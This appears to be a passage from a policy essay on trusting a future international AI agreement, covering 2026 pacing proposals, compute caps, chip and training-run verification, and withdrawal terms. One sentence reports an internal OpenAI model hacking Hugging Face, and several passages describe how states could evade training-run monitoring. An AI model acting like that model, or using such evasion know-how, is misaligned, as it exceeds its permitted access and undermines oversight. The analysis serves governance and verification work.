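The Soviet biological programme is the clearest support for Downs and colleagues' argument. The Soviet government carefully hid the programme, so confusion about the treaty's terms cannot explain the breach. The lack of inspections and penalties explains why cheating carried little risk, but not why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons. They may have acted partly out of a mistaken fear of the United States, and none of the theories here accounts well for such mistakes.

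Several of these causes contributed to the failure to disarm, but clearer terms alone would probably not have produced disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states refused such terms in the 1960s. The weak text of Article VI was therefore as much a result of their reluctance as a cause of the shortfall.

Legal force is a poor guide to which promises are kept. The Biological Weapons Convention and Article VI are binding, yet states have fallen short of both. The parallel cuts of 1991 were not binding, but they removed thousands of weapons. Promises are kept more often when each party has an assigned share, but not always. Every company in Seoul knew it had to produce its own framework, and some still have not. Penalties are an even poorer guide. Donors to the ozone fund risk little more than criticism if they fail to pay, yet most pay.

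Eleven promises are too few to show which features matter. If each of the seven features were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most 11. The features also tend to occur together. Every promise in the table with inspections had clear terms, assigned duties and a date, so nobody can tell from these cases what inspections would achieve without the rest. The promises are not independent, since the United States took part in nearly all of them, and they are not a random sample, because they include some of the best-known successes and failures.

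Selection may explain why some agreements combine inspectors, precise limits and a deadline. Governments that intend to keep a promise have less reason to resist these terms, while those that want to keep their options open will argue for softer language. States would then comply better with agreements that have these terms, even if the terms themselves had no effect.

Studying changes within a single treaty avoids some of these problems, because the parties and the weapons stay the same. Russia broke the INF Treaty after inspections ended, but nobody has shown that either side went far beyond New START's limits after inspections stopped there. Russia had an unusually strong desire for the missile that the INF Treaty banned, while under New START it was already close to the force it wanted. That difference in motive could explain both outcomes even if inspections had no effect.

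## How far a new AI agreement could be trusted

No treaty yet limits how powerful AI systems may become, so there is no compliance record to examine. Only proposals exist, and most leave out terms that outsiders would need to check whether the parties were complying.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one early count, the signers included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

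Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, complained that the letter understated the danger and hedged on whether society needs more time. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was meant to let people with different views of the risk sign the same text. Diplomats use vague wording for the same reason. But the letter's vagueness means that its signers have not agreed on when anyone should slow down.

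In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), outside testers would examine it, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block dangerous models. A company would also have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

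Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also delaying a large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these steps would buy:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
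| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because research would continue during it. Each of these figures is the middle of a wide range. Lifland concludes that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, which the United States cannot risk without a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research now to seek that deal. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

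Other company leaders have said they would like to go slower, but not alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no single company can risk starting one. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. These statements are far from an offer to pause if rivals do, because they don't include the speed, start date and way to check that a rival would need before accepting.

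Researchers have also drafted treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses as its template a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Such a cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and methods would still improve models below the limit.

### Triggers, judges and endings

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | When it ends |
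| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Waiting period in Amodei's plan | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | A "qualified agency" | After 60–90 days, or later if the agency decides |
| Power to block models in Amodei's plan | An "unacceptable risk to the public" | The government | Not stated |
| Company leaders' support for a joint slowdown | Rivals slow down too | Not stated | Not stated |
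| Treaty cap on training compute | A training run above a fixed size | Inspectors for the cap, perhaps an expert council for lifting it | When members agree that stronger AI is safe enough |

The compute cap has the clearest trigger, because a number of calculations is harder to dispute than a level of risk. Whether the waiting period applies depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that it would apply to every improvement. If it covered only large jumps, a company could make a series of small upgrades and use each one immediately.

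In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving the government power to block models. Lifland expects many disputed decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. Amodei also promises in the plan that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic can say when it believes that.

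The conditions for ending an agreement are the hardest part to define. Scher and colleagues would lift their cap after, among other things, an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work. A public statement against superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, sets similar conditions of "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". The consensus conditions don't specify how many scientists have to agree, or which ones.

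### Reasons for distrust and for hope

Governments have reason to be wary of a new promise. Donors paid climate finance late, the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons, and several AI companies loosened their pledges to pause. However, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles on time under inspection, and inspectors later watched the destruction of every declared chemical weapon. Neither country much wanted its chemical weapons by then, while governments and companies want AI very much. The missiles are the more encouraging precedent, because both countries later wanted such missiles again.

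A state could also gain far more by cheating on an AI agreement than on any earlier agreement. A factory that used banned CFCs saved some money, but a state that secretly built much stronger AI might gain a lasting military and economic lead. Leaders would value that lead less if they thought the AI might escape their control. Finke assumes that states willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, they would see cheating more as a danger to everyone, including themselves, than as a way to get ahead. Governments don't yet agree that AI is that dangerous, though accidents may change their minds. Shortly before the employees published their letter, an internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

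Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, argued that a treaty would need only the United States and China at first. Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind the American ones. Two governments can monitor each other more easily than 190 can, but a close race also makes each side more afraid of losing its place, and other countries may catch up. New START had only two members, and China's nuclear build-up outside the treaty still weakened it.

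Private companies do most AI development, so a government that signed an agreement would be promising to control firms that have their own reasons to resist. It may have more power over them than this suggests. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials reviewed it. Limits on training would be harder to check, however, because a company can train a new model in private for months, while customers notice at once when an existing one is withdrawn.

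Diplomacy usually moves much more slowly than AI development. The parallel nuclear cuts of 1991 were quick, but they came without inspections. Some smaller steps on AI are already under way. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's essay says that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Amodei also welcomes an American plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline would not limit anyone's AI, but it would give the two governments some practice in telling each other bad news.

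### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Much of this reasoning borrows from nuclear arms control, but many scholars think the two subjects are too different to compare. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics say that a nuclear weapon is a physical object with a narrow purpose, while AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster, and no AI event has alarmed the world as Hiroshima did.

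Two further differences complicate proposals to control AI chips the way governments control uranium. Chips give off no detectable radiation. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product and needs far fewer chips to run it than its makers needed to train it.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same objection could block an AI treaty. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on AI technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, says that such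 controls leave less room for cooperation and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Lifting the controls would give China more computing power before any inspections had begun, so each side has a reason to want the other to move first.

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the scholars in the review, points out that Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. If AI secrets leak as quickly, a state that cheated on an AI treaty to get a secret lead would soon lose that lead, so it would gain less by cheating. But leaks would also spread the dangerous methods that the treaty was meant to contain.

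The critics are right that inspectors cannot count algorithms as they count missiles, but their case is weaker against limits on very large training runs, which need buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Mauricio Baker, an author in the review, studied nuclear inspections and concluded that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as those inspections if governments focus on chips and develop the checking methods early.

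### When cheating would pay

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why a large prize makes an agreement harder to trust. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *L* if others catch it. Keeping the agreement is worth zero. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is below zero, so cheating does not pay, when:

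*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is 40. If a state would gain 10 by cheating in secret, a chance of detection above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, is enough to deter it. If it would gain 160, the chance has to exceed 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. An AI treaty would probably be closer to the second case. Harsher penalties could make up for weak inspections, but *L* would have to rise from 40 to 640 to lower the required chance of detection from 80% to 20%.

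The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses everything it gained. Under an AI agreement, the state might keep much of its gain, because a trained model still works after inspectors find out about it. If the state kept half of the 160, even certain detection would leave it 40 better off (80 minus the penalty of 40), and no inspection system could deter it. Inspectors therefore need to discover a forbidden training run before it ends, or the other members need a way to make the state delete the model.

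Monitors are also less likely to catch short violations than long ones. If they have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month, they have a 27% chance of catching one that lasts three months, and it would have to last 16 months for the chance to pass 80%. That detection rate may be good enough for a weapons factory that operates for years, but not for a training run that finishes in a few months.

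States also rarely value compliance at exactly zero. Suppose members share safety research and the benefits of approved AI systems, so that compliance is worth 60. The required chance of detection in the harder case then falls from 80% to 50%. If a state instead suspects that its rivals are cheating, and so values compliance at −20, the required chance rises to 90%. Good inspections make cheating riskier, and they also make compliance more valuable by reassuring honest members that others are not cheating.

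Companies respond to penalties that governments can ignore. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed AI safety laws. Such lawsuits would raise *L* for a company but do little to deter a government that had ordered a secret project. No court could award damages after a catastrophe on the scale that the proposals are meant to prevent.

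### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rival states could check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a model put forward for testing is the real one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. The table combines the main findings.

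| What to check | How | What it could miss | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of chips | Track sales, count chips on site, install cameras | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Inspections could start now, secure location signals from chips need more work |
| Large data centres | Measure electricity use and heat | What the computers are doing | Usable now for a rough check |
| Large training runs | Examine records, repeat samples of the work, limit links between chips | Training spread over many sites | Records usable now if the operator cooperates, secure meters inside chips need years |
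| Abilities of a model | Test it in a secure environment that both sides trust | Dangers that the tests don't reveal | Basic versions close, good tests still lacking |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking advanced chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Few companies can make these chips. In 2023 the main ones were TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, and they depend on specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and later check that they are still where their owners say. This works best for new chips. For those already sold, inspectors would first have to rely on what each country declared, as chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria.

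A data centre would log every job it ran. To check for a forbidden training run, inspectors would repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then work out whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden run. For example, a centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, 720,000 remain. A forbidden run that needs 6 million chip-hours would take more than eight months using only that centre's unexplained time. But ten such centres working together would have enough in a single month, so inspectors would have to check them all.

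Limits on the connections between chips could make it harder to use them together to train a model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology. However, training methods that need less communication are improving, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained fairly small models on chips spread across several continents.

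Software can also help spot suspicious work. In one set of tests with cooperative operators, it distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. If it misclassified 5% of jobs of each kind, and 20 of 1,000 large jobs were secret training runs, it would catch 19 of them but also flag 49 legitimate jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate all 68, and the owners of the legitimate ones might resent it. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are trying to fool it.

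A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would leave some of the danger in place, even if that computing power could be measured perfectly. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power each year, so a fixed cap gradually permits stronger models. Developers can also improve a finished model with a small amount of extra training, or by letting it run longer on each question. A treaty would need to lower its cap from time to time or test what models can do.

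The most useful tools for a treaty are also the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure monitoring hardware inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a separate device for existing chips in under two years. Neither kind has to be impossible to break, because although a state laboratory might defeat the protection on a few chips, it could hardly do so on thousands without leaving traces. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip of a given type.

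A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on people: inspectors in data centres, auditors reading records, and employees willing to report a violation. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often take the place of missing technology. Such access would be more intrusive than most governments and companies are used to, because inspectors might see trade or military secrets. Some proposals would instead let a foreign authority switch chips off remotely. That would give the chip-making countries great power over other countries, and many states would probably refuse.

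### How members could leave

Finke looked at past treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending its restrictions once they had achieved their purpose. The treaties mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. An AI agreement would need both kinds of provision, since most of its supporters want to develop stronger AI once they know how to do it safely.

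The recommended agreement would cap training compute for five years, starting immediately. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and the members would have to approve them. The conditions would have to cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

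Setting the conditions later makes sense, because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Finke gives the example of a defence against harmful requests that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too early.

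Because the treaty has a deadline, a member that wants the cap to disappear can reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a country that was behind could hold back the leaders indefinitely. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide. That would reduce the power of a single objector, but members would argue about who belongs to the group. Five years may also be too short for the inspectors, because by Ansari's figures the best monitoring hardware might not spread until after the agreement had expired.

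The notice period is four months because a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to match the members and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one was ready. The period is fairly short compared with those in a study of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten of which were longer. But four months is more than half of the seven-month American lead over China, so a country that decided to leave could lose much of its advantage, or close much of the gap, depending on who used the time better.

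An easy exit can persuade cautious governments to join. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that a treaty will benefit it by 10 and a 20% chance that an outsider will catch up, in which case it would lose 60 by staying. If it can never leave, the treaty's expected value is 8 − 12 = −4, and the government will refuse to sign. If it can leave in time to limit the loss to 10, the expected value is 8 − 2 = 6, and it will join. The other members gain a partner, but there is a 20% chance that it will leave.

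That risk can weaken the promise from the start. A company that expects the treaty to collapse will keep buying chips and preparing for its end, and its government will hesitate to give up anything that it can't quickly rebuild. A member can also withdraw to avoid a penalty, as Canada did when it left the Kyoto Protocol. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited the size and guns of warships, and nobody could end it for about 14 years. Even so, several members violated its terms or its spirit before Japan gave notice.

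Letting members leave after a short notice period seems better than forbidding them to leave, because a government that feels trapped may cheat in secret, and its rivals would get no warning. The members could still discourage leaving. Inspectors could stay until the last day of the notice period, and chip-making members could agree in advance to stop selling chips to any country that leaves. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires a year's notice, and a member at war remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could borrow the wartime rule, since a government would be most tempted to abandon its limits in a crisis.

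### Other promises about existential risks

Climate finance is a good guide to promises to fund work on existential risks, such as vaccines or early warning of a pandemic. Each donor needs an assigned share and a baseline. Payment that arrives two years late is still useful, unless the disaster comes first.

Promises of restraint leave less room for violations. The Montreal Protocol could tolerate some illegal CFC production because the damage depended on the total. With an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI, one violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of ten states is 95% likely to keep its promise, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is only 60%. With three states it is 86%. A high average rate of compliance is therefore much less reassuring here than in environmental policy, and it helps if only a few states are capable of causing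 such harm.

Biological weapons lack that advantage, because many laboratories have the skills to make them and they require no scarce component comparable to AI chips. But states may gain less from cheating. American officials in 1969 thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and a government that still believes this is easier to deter. Terrorist groups are not bound by treaties and may not care about penalties, so states also have to control access to dangerous materials.

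The gain from cheating can also grow as an agreement succeeds. Twenty hidden nuclear warheads hardly matter when two rivals have 4,000 each, but they could decide a war if both sides have officially gone down to zero. Similarly, the stricter a cap on AI training is, the smaller a secret project can be and still get ahead of everyone else, and smaller projects are easier to hide. States could therefore begin with loose limits and the inspections they have now, and tighten the limits only as fast as the inspections improve. But the early limits might permit the systems that the agreement was supposed to prevent.
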